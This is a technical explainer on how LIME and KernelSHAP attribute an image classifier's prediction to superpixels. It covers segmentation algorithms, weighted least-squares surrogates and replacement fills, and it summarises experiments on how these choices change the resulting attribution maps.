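# How LIME and KernelSHAP compute pixel attributions by regression on masked superpixels

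## The problem and the steps both methods share

LIME and KernelSHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, each method takes one image and one class, such as "dog", and returns a number for every region of the image. This number, called the region's attribution, estimates how much the region raised (if positive) or lowered (if negative) the classifier's score for that class. Both methods use only the scores the classifier returns for the images they send it, not its weights, gradients or training data, so the same code works for a neural network, a random forest or a commercial API.

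LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the older of the two methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether a model deserves trust. In one of their examples, a text classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's output showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

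A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped LIME with five other techniques as "additive feature attribution methods". They regarded LIME's way of weighting its data as heuristic and replaced it with another, the Shapley kernel. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe KernelSHAP as the special case of LIME that uses the Shapley kernel and no penalty on the coefficients.

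### Why regions and not pixels

Treating each pixel as a separate feature would give the regression too many unknowns. A 299 by 299 image, the usual input size of Google's Inception V3 network, has 89,401 pixels. A linear regression with one coefficient per pixel and an intercept has 89,402 unknowns. Without further assumptions, determining them takes at least 89,402 queries, while LIME makes 1,000 by default.

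Single pixels also carry very little signal. In *LIME*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, Verena Haunschmid reasons that many pixels together contribute to a class, so randomly changing individual ones would probably not change the prediction much. Zintgraf and colleagues start from the same expectation in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) and remove whole patches at a time. But in an earlier version of their work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), they were surprised to find that removing one pixel, with all three of its colour values, did change the prediction. Hiding one pixel can therefore have a real effect, but that effect can still be too small to recover from a regression in which thousands of other pixels change at the same time.

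Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that people cannot understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

Both methods therefore work with superpixels. A superpixel is a group of pixels, usually contiguous and similar in colour, that the method keeps or hides as one unit. A typical image is divided into a few dozen to about a hundred superpixels. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of LIME for images, illustrates the method with an image divided into 72.

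Using superpixels instead of pixels lowers the resolution of an explanation and also limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent regions captures what the model responds to. KernelSHAP has the same limitation when it runs on superpixels.

### The procedure in six steps

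Both methods divide the image into $d$ superpixels and use masks to choose which ones to keep. A mask is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, where $z_j = 1$ keeps superpixel $j$ and $z_j = 0$ hides it. The mask of all ones represents the original image.

1. Partition the image into $d$ superpixels, so that every pixel belongs to exactly one of them.
2. Draw a number of masks, $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(n)}$.
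3. Build one altered image per mask. Where the mask keeps a superpixel, its pixels stay as they are; where the mask hides it, a replacement value goes in, such as grey or the superpixel's own mean colour. If pixel $u$ lies in superpixel $j$, with original value $x_u$ and replacement value $r_u$, its new value is $z_j x_u + (1 - z_j) r_u$.
4. Query the classifier on each altered image and record its score for the chosen class. This number is the masked output, $v(z)$.
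5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the masked outputs from the masks.
6. Map the coefficients back to pixels, for instance by colouring every pixel with the coefficient of its superpixel.

Step 4 accounts for nearly all the computing time when the classifier is a large network. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network, but under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, with 5,000 samples on a laptop. A classifier normally returns scores for all its classes at once, so the same altered images can explain both "dog" and "cat", with a separate regression for each. Ribeiro and colleagues explained three labels for one picture, to which the network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and got a different set of superpixels for each label.

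After step 4, the calculation no longer uses the image or the classifier. The regression depends only on a table of $n$ rows, each holding a mask and its masked output, and on the weights given to those rows. LIME and KernelSHAP differ in which masks enter the table and in how the regression treats them. Anyone comparing the two methods should use the same partition, replacement values and final display for both, because otherwise a difference between the maps may come from those choices rather than from the methods.

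### Which score to explain

"The classifier's score" can mean either a logit or a probability, and the choice affects the numerical results. A classification network usually computes one unbounded number per class, called the logit, then applies the softmax function to convert the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Ribeiro and colleagues define the score being explained as the probability, while Sarpong and Commey define it as the logit.

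*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), compares logits and probabilities as targets for the linear model. A linear model can output any real number, so logits are the more natural target, whereas a model fitted to probabilities can predict an impossible value such as 1.2. However, coefficients fitted to logits describe changes in a quantity further removed from the classifier's final decision. The book also considers using a sigmoid function to keep the linear model's output between 0 and 1, but the contributions then no longer add up on the probability scale, and the model loses the simple interpretation that made the linear form attractive.

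Measuring a model's output in log-odds instead of probability can greatly change the relative sizes of superpixels' effects. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is unbounded. Suppose that revealing one superpixel raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and revealing another raises it from 0.98 to 0.99. The two effects are equal in probability, but in log-odds they are 0.04 and 0.70, so the second is more than seventeen times the first. According to its documentation, SHAP, the Python library that implements KernelSHAP, keeps the model's own units by default and converts probabilities to log-odds if the user selects the "logit" option.

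With many classes, the probability of one class also depends on the logits of all the others. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, hiding the cat may leave the dog's logit unchanged but raise the dog's probability, because the cat's logit falls. In that case, the cat's superpixel correctly gets a negative attribution when the explained score is the dog's probability, and zero when it is the dog's logit.

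### The surrogate and weighted least squares

The model that step 5 fits is called the surrogate, because it stands in for the classifier on masked versions of this one image. It has the form

$$g(z) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j z_j .$$

The intercept $b_0$ is the surrogate's prediction when every superpixel is hidden. Keeping superpixel $j$ adds $b_j$ to the prediction, whatever else is visible. The coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_d$ are the attributions. This form defines Lundberg and Lee's additive family. It is a drastic simplification, because the classifier can give a different output for each of the $2^d$ possible masks, while the surrogate has only $d + 1$ parameters. With 72 superpixels, there are more than $10^{21}$ masks and the surrogate has 73 parameters.

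Since the surrogate cannot in general match every masked output, the regression needs a rule for choosing among imperfect fits. For each mask, take the residual, the gap $v(z) - g(z)$ between the classifier's output and the surrogate's prediction. Square it, so that errors in opposite directions do not cancel and large errors count disproportionately. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of these squares as small as possible. Weighted least squares first multiplies each square by a weight $\pi(z)$, which expresses how much a good fit on that mask matters:

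$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi\big(z^{(i)}\big)\,\Big(v\big(z^{(i)}\big) - g\big(z^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The function $\pi$ that assigns the weights is called the kernel. LIME's default cosine kernel gives more weight to masks that keep most of the image, while KernelSHAP's kernel gives more weight to masks that keep very few superpixels or nearly all of them.

To see what the weights do, strip the surrogate down to its intercept. The task is then to choose one number $b_0$ to represent all the outputs. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

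$$b_0 = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i v_i}{\sum_i \pi_i},$$

the weighted average. With outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 and equal weights, the answer is 0.5. If the second output has three times the weight of the first, the answer moves to 0.65.

Now add a single superpixel. The surrogate has one free value for the images that hide it, $b_0$, and another for the images that keep it, $b_0 + b_1$. Each settles at the weighted average of its own group, so the coefficient $b_1$ is the difference between the two averages. This is the intuition to carry over to larger cases, although with several superpixels the groups overlap and the calculation has to find all the coefficients together. The derivative with respect to each of the $d + 1$ unknowns must be zero, which gives $d + 1$ linear equations. In matrix form the solution is

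$$b = (A^\top W A)^{-1} A^\top W v,$$

where $A$ has one row per mask (a leading 1 for the intercept, followed by the mask's zeros and ones), $W$ is a diagonal matrix holding the weights, and $v$ lists the masked outputs. The inverse exists only if the masks vary enough. Two superpixels that are always kept or hidden together, for example, give identical columns in $A$, and the data then contain no information about how to split the credit between them.

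The equations also have a reading in plain terms. At the solution the weighted residuals sum to zero over all the masks, and again over the masks that keep superpixel $j$, for every $j$. The surrogate can be badly wrong on individual images, but its errors balance out for each superpixel. (LIME's default adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which disturbs this balance slightly.)

Without such a penalty, the kernel does not affect the fitted coefficients when the classifier's masked outputs are exactly additive. The true coefficients then make every residual zero, so any positive weights give the same answer, provided the masks vary enough to determine one. The kernel starts to matter when superpixels interact, meaning that the effect of revealing one depends on whether another is visible.

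### A running example

The smallest useful example has one such interaction. An image of 10,000 pixels shows a dog on a lawn, and the partition has produced three superpixels: the head (1,000 pixels), the body (3,000) and the grass (6,000). The classifier's "dog" score, here a probability, follows the formula

$$v(z) = 0.1 + 0.4\,z_1 + 0.1\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_1 z_2,$$

with $z_1$ for the head, $z_2$ for the body and $z_3$ for the grass. The example is fictional, and no real classifier comes with a formula like this; LIME and KernelSHAP would have access only to the right-hand column of the table below.

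| Head $z_1$ | Body $z_2$ | Grass $z_3$ | Masked output $v(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The grass, the largest of the three regions, never changes the score. The head raises it by 0.4 when the body is hidden and by 0.7 when the body is visible. The body raises it by 0.1 when the head is hidden and by 0.4 when the head is visible. The head's effect still depends on the body if the score is converted to log-odds, where the head adds 2.20 when the body is hidden and 3.58 when it is visible.

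So the head has no single contribution to the output. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with an even simpler case, a model that multiplies two features. If both features start out absent, each gets half the credit, but if the first is already present, the second gets all of it. An additive surrogate must still assign the head one number. Its four coefficients cannot fit all eight outputs in the table, so the weights on the rows determine which compromise the regression produces.

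## Dividing the image into superpixels

The dog example started with an image already divided into head, body and grass. For a real photograph, a segmentation algorithm has to divide the image before the first query to the classifier. LIME's Python implementation uses quickshift unless the user picks another algorithm, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still describes quickshift as the default. KernelSHAP has no segmentation step. It divides the output among whatever features the user defines, so anyone who applies it to an image has to choose a segmentation algorithm first.

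### Quickshift

Quickshift looks for groups of pixels that lie close together both in the image and in colour. It has four steps.

1. Treat every pixel as a point with five coordinates: two for its position and three for its colour. The colour coordinates usually come from the CIELAB system, in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences.
2. Estimate how densely other points surround each point.
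3. Link each pixel to the nearest point that has a higher density.
4. Cut every link that is longer than a maximum distance. The pixels that remain connected form one superpixel.

The links from any pixel lead to pixels of increasing density until they reach a peak, and the pixels whose links end at the same peak form a superpixel.

For two pixels $i$ and $j$ with positions $p_i, p_j$ and colours $c_i, c_j$, the distance and the density are

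$$\delta_{ij} = \sqrt{\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2 + \gamma^2 \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a setting called the ratio and $h$ is the kernel size. This kernel is unrelated to the one that weights the masks in the regression. *Quick shift superpixels*, a tutorial for the computer-vision library VLFeat, explains that a larger ratio gives more importance to colour. LIME sets the ratio to 0.2, the kernel size to 4 and the maximum distance to 200.

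At a ratio of 0.2, five units of colour count as much as one pixel of distance. For example, two pixels might be 3 columns and 4 rows apart and differ by 60 on CIELAB's lightness scale, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Their positions contribute a distance of 5 and their colours a distance of 12, which combine to 13. If they had the same colour, each would add 0.46 to the other's density. With this colour difference, each adds only about 0.005, so pixels on opposite sides of a strong edge have little effect on each other's density.

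LIME's maximum distance of 200 is oddly high. It is 50 times the kernel size, whereas VLFeat suggests a small multiple. In practice the limit never cuts anything, because the implementation that LIME calls searches for a denser point only within three kernel sizes in each direction, here 12 pixels. Two points inside that window cannot be more than about 55 apart, even if their colours are as different as a screen can show. At LIME's settings, the window separates the superpixels, because a pixel with no denser point inside it becomes a peak. With a much lower limit, step 4 would make cuts. The function's reference entry, pydocs' *quickshift*, gives 10 as the default, and higher values of either the limit or the kernel size lead to fewer segments.

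Quickshift has no setting for the number of superpixels. The number depends on the image's content and on its resolution, since the kernel size is measured in pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui observed an average of 60 superpixels on ImageNet-type photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 1,490 pixels per superpixel, roughly a 39-by-39 square. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, they reduced the kernel size to 1.

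### SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and grids

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is the most common alternative, and it lets the user ask for a number of superpixels, $k$. It is a version of k-means, the standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid. In an image of $N$ pixels their spacing is $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, or 42 pixels for 50 superpixels in a 299 by 299 image. It then shifts each centre slightly, to the spot in the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge. Every pixel joins the nearest centre according to

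$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the image and $m$ the compactness. The centres move to the mean colour and position of their pixels, and the two steps repeat until the centres settle. Finally, SLIC attaches any stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel. Because each centre competes only for pixels in a square of side $2S$ around it, the running time depends on the size of the image and not on $k$.

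The compactness $m$ is the colour difference that counts as much as one grid spacing of distance between a pixel and a centre. With a small $m$ the superpixels follow colour edges and become ragged, and with a very large $m$ they approach squares.

The R package for LIME uses SLIC instead of quickshift, with a default target of 50 superpixels. VisuaLIME, another Python implementation, sets the target to 250 if the user selects SLIC, and its quickshift settings (kernel size 5, maximum distance 6, ratio 0.7) also differ from LIME's. Two people who both report running LIME on the same photograph can therefore have fitted regressions of very different sizes.

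Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method treats the image as a graph whose nodes are pixels and whose edges connect neighbouring pixels, each weighted by the difference in colour. It starts with each pixel as its own region and goes through the edges from the smallest difference to the largest. It merges the two regions that an edge connects if the difference is no larger than the variation inside each region plus an allowance that shrinks as the region grows. A parameter called the scale sets this allowance. According to the documentation of scikit-image, a Python image-processing library, the scale controls the number and size of the final regions only indirectly, and their sizes can vary greatly within one image.

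A plain grid divides the image into rectangles regardless of its content, so the grid lines cut through objects. However, the user knows the exact number of cells in advance, and every cell has the same area.

### What the partition settles in advance

None of these segmentation algorithms uses the classifier. LIME can therefore use the same superpixels to explain two networks' outputs for the same photograph of a dog, even if one network recognises dog breeds and the other detects blurred pictures. A crisp outline around the dog in the finished map comes from the segmentation algorithm, so it is not evidence that the classifier separates the dog from its background.

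The regression also cannot distinguish between pixels in the same superpixel. Suppose the dog in the running example has a coat the colour of dry grass, and the algorithm merges body and grass into one superpixel of 9,000 pixels. The table of masked outputs shrinks to four rows: 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.2 with only the merged region visible, 0.5 with only the head visible, and 0.9 with both visible. If all four masks have equal weight, the merged region's coefficient is the mean output with the region visible, 0.55, minus the mean with it hidden, 0.30, which gives 0.25. The body alone would have received the same value from the full table under equal weights, but the map now extends it to 6,000 pixels of grass that never affect the score. If one detail in a superpixel raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the effects cancel and the superpixel's attribution is zero.

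Cutting an object into several superpixels causes a different error. The pieces share the object's credit, so each may rank below a less important region that stayed whole.

Finer partitions reduce the merging problem but add unknowns to the regression. With LIME's default of 1,000 masks, there are about 20 masks per unknown at 50 superpixels and only 4 at 250. A user who wants more detail therefore has to query the model more times or accept noisier coefficients.

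### Experiments that vary the segmentation

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) ran an early test in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, with a test accuracy of 96.4%, and selected 100 images of infected cells that each contained a single visible sign of the parasite. The network classified 85 correctly. For these 85, they compared LIME's top-ranked superpixel with the area that people had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the overlap of two areas by their union, so that 1 is a perfect match.

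Default quickshift scored 0.52 on average. Felzenszwalb's method scored 0.86, SLIC 0.96, and compact watershed, which grows regions outward from evenly spread markers, 0.98. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other three methods to maximise this same score on this task. When they tuned quickshift as well, it rose to 0.89, so most of its apparent disadvantage came from its settings, not the algorithm. The score also depends on agreement with people, so a partition that outlines the parasite neatly will score well whether the network relied on the whole parasite or only part of it. The study does show that changing the segmentation can greatly change LIME's top-ranked region even when the classifier stays the same.

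Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared the effect of segmentation with that of the attribution method, including the choice between LIME and SHAP. They combined two segmentations with five ways of calculating attributions, and also varied the masks, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. One segmentation was a 7 by 7 grid and the other was SLIC with 49 centres, so the number of superpixels was nearly equal. To score an explanation, they covered the image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and subtracted the network's average confidence in the second run from that in the first. A higher score is better.

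Replacing the grid with SLIC raised the score from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points for LIME and from 14.6 to 17.5 for SHAP. The gap between LIME and SHAP was at most 0.4 points on either segmentation. This small gap is less reliable evidence than the gain from SLIC, because the averages include mask schemes that hide, or keep, one superpixel at a time. All the methods produce the same ranking under those schemes, which narrows the gap between them. The regressions also differ from the real methods. The "LIME" version gives every mask equal weight, and the "SHAP" version multiplies the masks and outputs by the Shapley kernel before an ordinary fit, rather than weighting the squared errors by it.

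In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied the same question on scanned pages, where colour is a poor guide to structure. They explained a ResNet-50's classifications of invoices, budgets and forms, and compared quickshift and SLIC with grids and with text boxes found by a character-recognition program. They measured stability by repeating LIME with new random masks and calculating the rank correlation between the results. The surrogate's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the masked outputs that the linear model accounts for. They also revealed the regions in order of importance (insertion) and hid them in the same order (deletion). A good explanation gives a high average confidence during insertion and a low one during deletion.

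| Segmentation | Rank correlation between runs | Surrogate $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

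The number of regions seems to explain stability better than their match to the document's layout, which Telnoff and colleagues credit for much of the improvement. The most stable partition was the 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text, and surrounding the same text boxes with ever finer grids lowered the correlation from 0.843 to 0.615. Stability also fell across individual images as the number of segments rose.

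The text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, but they leave the rest of the page out of the partition. When Telnoff and colleagues added the remainder as a single extra region, insertion fell to 0.179 and deletion rose to 0.359. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how the experiment treats the background.

Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals the class, and networks trained on it are known to use the code as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 documents, Telnoff and colleagues found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code's region was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Someone checking the network with SLIC superpixels would probably have missed the problem. Telnoff and colleagues think the superpixels merge the small code with the surrounding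 background, which dilutes its importance. This explanation seems incomplete, because hiding a superpixel that contains the whole code and some blank paper still removes the code. It may matter as much that SLIC can split the code across several superpixels and that using many superpixels adds noise.

### Segments from foundation models

Another approach is to replace colour clustering with a neural network that has learned to outline objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) does this with Segment Anything, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model. In the paper's variant of LIME, called DSEG-LIME, the model proposes segments for the whole image. Many of these overlap, such as a car and its door. DSEG-LIME discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels, arranges the others in a tree with parts below wholes, and uses the top level. It assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment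 and then runs LIME as usual. If the user wants more detail, a second round splits the most important segments into their parts and fits a new regression.

Knab and colleagues tested this on 100 images with the network EfficientNet-B4. They tuned four conventional algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 per image. Each explanation highlighted up to three segments. They counted how often the predicted class changed when they removed the highlighted segments and how often it stayed the same when they kept only those segments. In a separate study, 87 online participants rated explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5. The figures below are for standard LIME.

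| Segmentation | Class changes without the highlighted segments (of 100) | Class survives on them alone (of 100) | Compactness (lower is smaller) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

The large gain is in the first column. The highlighted areas were somewhat bigger with Segment Anything than with SLIC, which helps, but the difference is too small to explain 72 against 39. A likelier reason is that one segment often covers the whole object. Removing that segment removes the whole dog, whereas the network can still recognise a dog that has lost three of its eight colour-based superpixels. Using whole-object segments makes the explanation more complete but no more precise about what the network used.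 Standard LIME did worse with Segment Anything (1.12, where lower is better) than with SLIC (0.81) on the test that removes segments one by one until the class changes, though three modified versions of LIME did better with Segment Anything. Stability barely differed between the segmentations, which fits the idea that it depends mostly on the number of segments.

Participants chose the object-shaped segments as the best in 60% of cases. But they were judging whether an explanation made intuitive sense, and Knab and colleagues caution that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. A segment in the shape of a dog looks like a good reason for the label "dog" even if the network responded only to the collar. In one of their examples, EfficientNet-B4 classified a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra, and the top-level segmentation highlighted the entire animal. Only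 the second round, with smaller segments, picked out the parts with zebra-like markings.

Explain Any Concept (EAC), which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, also uses Segment Anything, but combines it with Shapley values. Knab and colleagues compared EAC with DSEG-LIME on 50 images classified by a ResNet. Removing the highlighted segments changed the predicted class in 38 cases with EAC and 27 with DSEG-LIME, but EAC took about 40 times as long. This is weak evidence of how LIME and KernelSHAP compare, because both treat the network as a black box, while EAC uses its internal representations.

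Object segmentation can also fail. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand of a similar colour, Segment Anything returned the whole image as one segment, while SLIC still divided it. With a single superpixel, the regression can only compare the photograph with its replacement, so every pixel gets the same attribution.

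## Filling in the hidden superpixels

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME and KernelSHAP must fill each hidden superpixel with replacement values. The choice of those values can change the result more than the choice between the two methods.

### From a mask to an image

Most implementations fill the hidden superpixels with the corresponding pixels from a replacement image of the same size. In the masking formula, $z_j x_u + (1 - z_j) r_u$, the replacement value $r_u$ is the value of pixel $u$ in the replacement image. For a colour image, the formula applies to the red, green and blue values separately.

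There are five common ways to choose the replacement values:

- **The superpixel's own mean colour.** This is LIME's default. A patch of brown fur becomes a flat brown patch of the same shape.
- **A fixed colour**, usually black or a grey close to the average colour of the training images.
- **A blurred copy** of the original image.
- **Samples from a background set.** The hidden region comes from other photographs, and the masked output is the classifier's average score over several of them.
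- **Generative inpainting.** A neural network trained to complete damaged pictures paints in something plausible.

Inpainting does not quite fit the formula, because the replacement values depend on the whole mask. The network generates them from the visible parts of the image. If only the dog's head is hidden, the network may fill in a new head, but if the body is hidden too, it may fill in lawn.

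The replacement values are part of the definition of $v(z)$. The eight outputs in the dog example are for one particular fill. A different fill would leave the last row at 0.9, because that mask hides nothing, but it could change the other seven, and both methods would then be explaining a different function. In Sarpong and Commey's view, how this function is defined is often the most consequential choice in attribution with Shapley values.

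Neither method requires a particular fill. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to study, and how to summarise the effects. In their list, LIME for images replaces hidden features with fixed default values, while KernelSHAP averages over background data. Because the choices are independent, LIME can also use background samples and KernelSHAP can use mean colours.

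### SHAP's definition and two approximations

Lundberg and Lee start from a definition that does not mention replacement at all. Let $f$ be the classifier's score, $x_S$ the visible part of the image and $X$ a random image from the data. Lundberg and Lee define the masked output as a conditional expectation,

$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

which is the average score over all images that agree with this one wherever it is visible. With only the dog's head visible, that means all photographs with exactly this head in exactly this place. No dataset contains enough of them, so Lundberg and Lee simplify the expression in two steps.

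First, they assume that the hidden features are independent of the visible ones. The hidden part, $X_{\bar S}$, can then come from any image in the data:

$$v(z) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Second, they assume that the model is linear. The average of the outputs then equals the output for the average input, so a single fixed replacement is enough:

$$v(z) \approx f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\big).$$

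The second step saves a lot of computation, since each mask now takes one query instead of one for every background image.

A small example shows how much the two assumptions can matter. Suppose every photograph in a collection has two regions, which are either both bright (1) or both dark (0), and half the photographs are bright. The classifier's score is 1 if both regions are brighter than 0.6, and 0 otherwise. Now suppose we hide the right-hand region of a bright photograph.

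- Under the conditional expectation, the left region is bright, so the right one must be bright too, and the output is 1.
- Under independence, the right region comes from any photograph, bright half the time, and the output is 0.5.
- With a fixed replacement, the right region gets the average brightness of 0.5, which is below the threshold, and the output is 0.

The output on the full photograph is 1, so revealing the right-hand region adds 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the assumptions.

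The practical fills correspond to these expressions only loosely:

| Fill | Closest expression | Where it departs |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Conditional expectation | Usually one plausible completion, not an average over all of them |
| Background samples | Independent features | A limited number of samples |
| Average colour of the dataset | Independent features and a linear model | Often one colour for the whole image, not an average for each pixel |
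| Black | Same form, one fixed replacement | Black is not the average of ordinary photographs |
| Superpixel's mean colour, or blur | Same form, one fixed replacement | Calculated from the hidden pixels themselves |

Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's replacement as equivalent to the last of the three expressions, and they describe it for images as an average of neighbouring pixels. But LIME's default fills each hidden superpixel with the mean colour of its own pixels. An expectation based only on the visible part of the image could not use those pixels. Mean colour and blur therefore both retain some of the content they are meant to remove.

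Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional expectation is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but it can give credit to regions that the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier in the example uses only the left region. With both regions hidden, the conditional expectation is 0.5. Revealing the bright right region raises it to 1, because the left one must then be bright too. The right region gets credit for being informative about the left one, although changing it would never change the score. If the regions are treated as independent, the right one gets no credit, but the classifier then has to score mismatched images that never occur in the collection. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent, and neighbouring regions of a photograph rarely are.

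### When hiding a region changes nothing

LIME's default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, cannot hide a superpixel of uniform colour. Every pixel already has that colour, so the fill doesn't change the image or the classifier's output. The region therefore appears to have no effect, however much the classifier depends on it.

Suppose a model that recognises beach photographs calculates its score as $0.2 + 0.5m$, where $m$ is the average brightness of the sky. The sky is one superpixel, and all its pixels have a brightness of 0.6, so the score is 0.5. The table shows the effect of replacing the sky with different values.

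| Replacement | Brightness | Score with the sky hidden | Attribution of the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| White | 1 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

None of these numbers is a mistake. Each one correctly compares the sky with its replacement. (The score here is linear, which keeps the sums simple. If the model combines several regions, LIME's fitted coefficient for an unchanging superpixel can stray slightly from zero.)

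Filling hidden superpixels with black causes the same problem in dark regions. Garreau and Mardaoui showed this with a handwritten digit on a black background and a linear function that gave its largest weights to the lower right corner. The superpixel in that corner got a coefficient of zero because its pixels were already black. A black cat or a dark tumour could be missing from an attribution map for the same reason.

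The default of filling each hidden superpixel with its mean colour is particularly awkward with quickshift or SLIC, because the better they group pixels of similar colour, the less the fill changes the image. In most photographs a superpixel still has some texture, which the fill removes, but its colour and outline remain.

An object hidden by a flat colour can still be recognisable from its outline. *Inpainting Insights* tested eight simple fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black and the mean colours of the superpixel, its neighbours and the whole image. LIME ranked the plaster as the most important superpixel with an inpainted fill but with none of these eight, probably because a flat patch in the shape of a plaster still looks like one. The test used a single image, chosen because default LIME had failed on it, and the evidence that the network used the plaster comes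 from the network's gradients.

### Missingness bias

A fill can also change the output too much. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as "freight car" with probability 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey superpixels covered the background and left the car visible. A regression fitted to outputs like these would attribute the "freight car" prediction to the background.

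The network often classifies the altered images as something else. Agarwal and Nguyen generated 100,000 of them by greying out superpixels in 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5% of these images to just three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom with overlapping grey caps. For one photograph of a dog, the probability of the dog's class was close to zero almost regardless of which superpixels were grey, and LIME's map changed with every new set of random masks.

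Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this kind of distortion missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they measured it in two kinds of network, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs the image to be complete. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could delete patches, but for the ResNet they painted the patches black.

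Blacking out half of each image shifted the ResNet's predictions towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the image. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class. Other fixed colours and random noise affected the ResNet about as much as black. Blur affected it less, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred images. The bias also appeared with SLIC superpixels instead of square patches.

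They then ran LIME with 1,000 masks per image and eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or the maximum. For the ResNet, the top-ranked patches under two different colours agreed little more than random selections would. This test is harsher than normal practice, since few people would fill an image with pure magenta, and results from grey and mean-colour fills would probably agree better. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because deleting a token involves no colour, so their agreement does not show that they were right.

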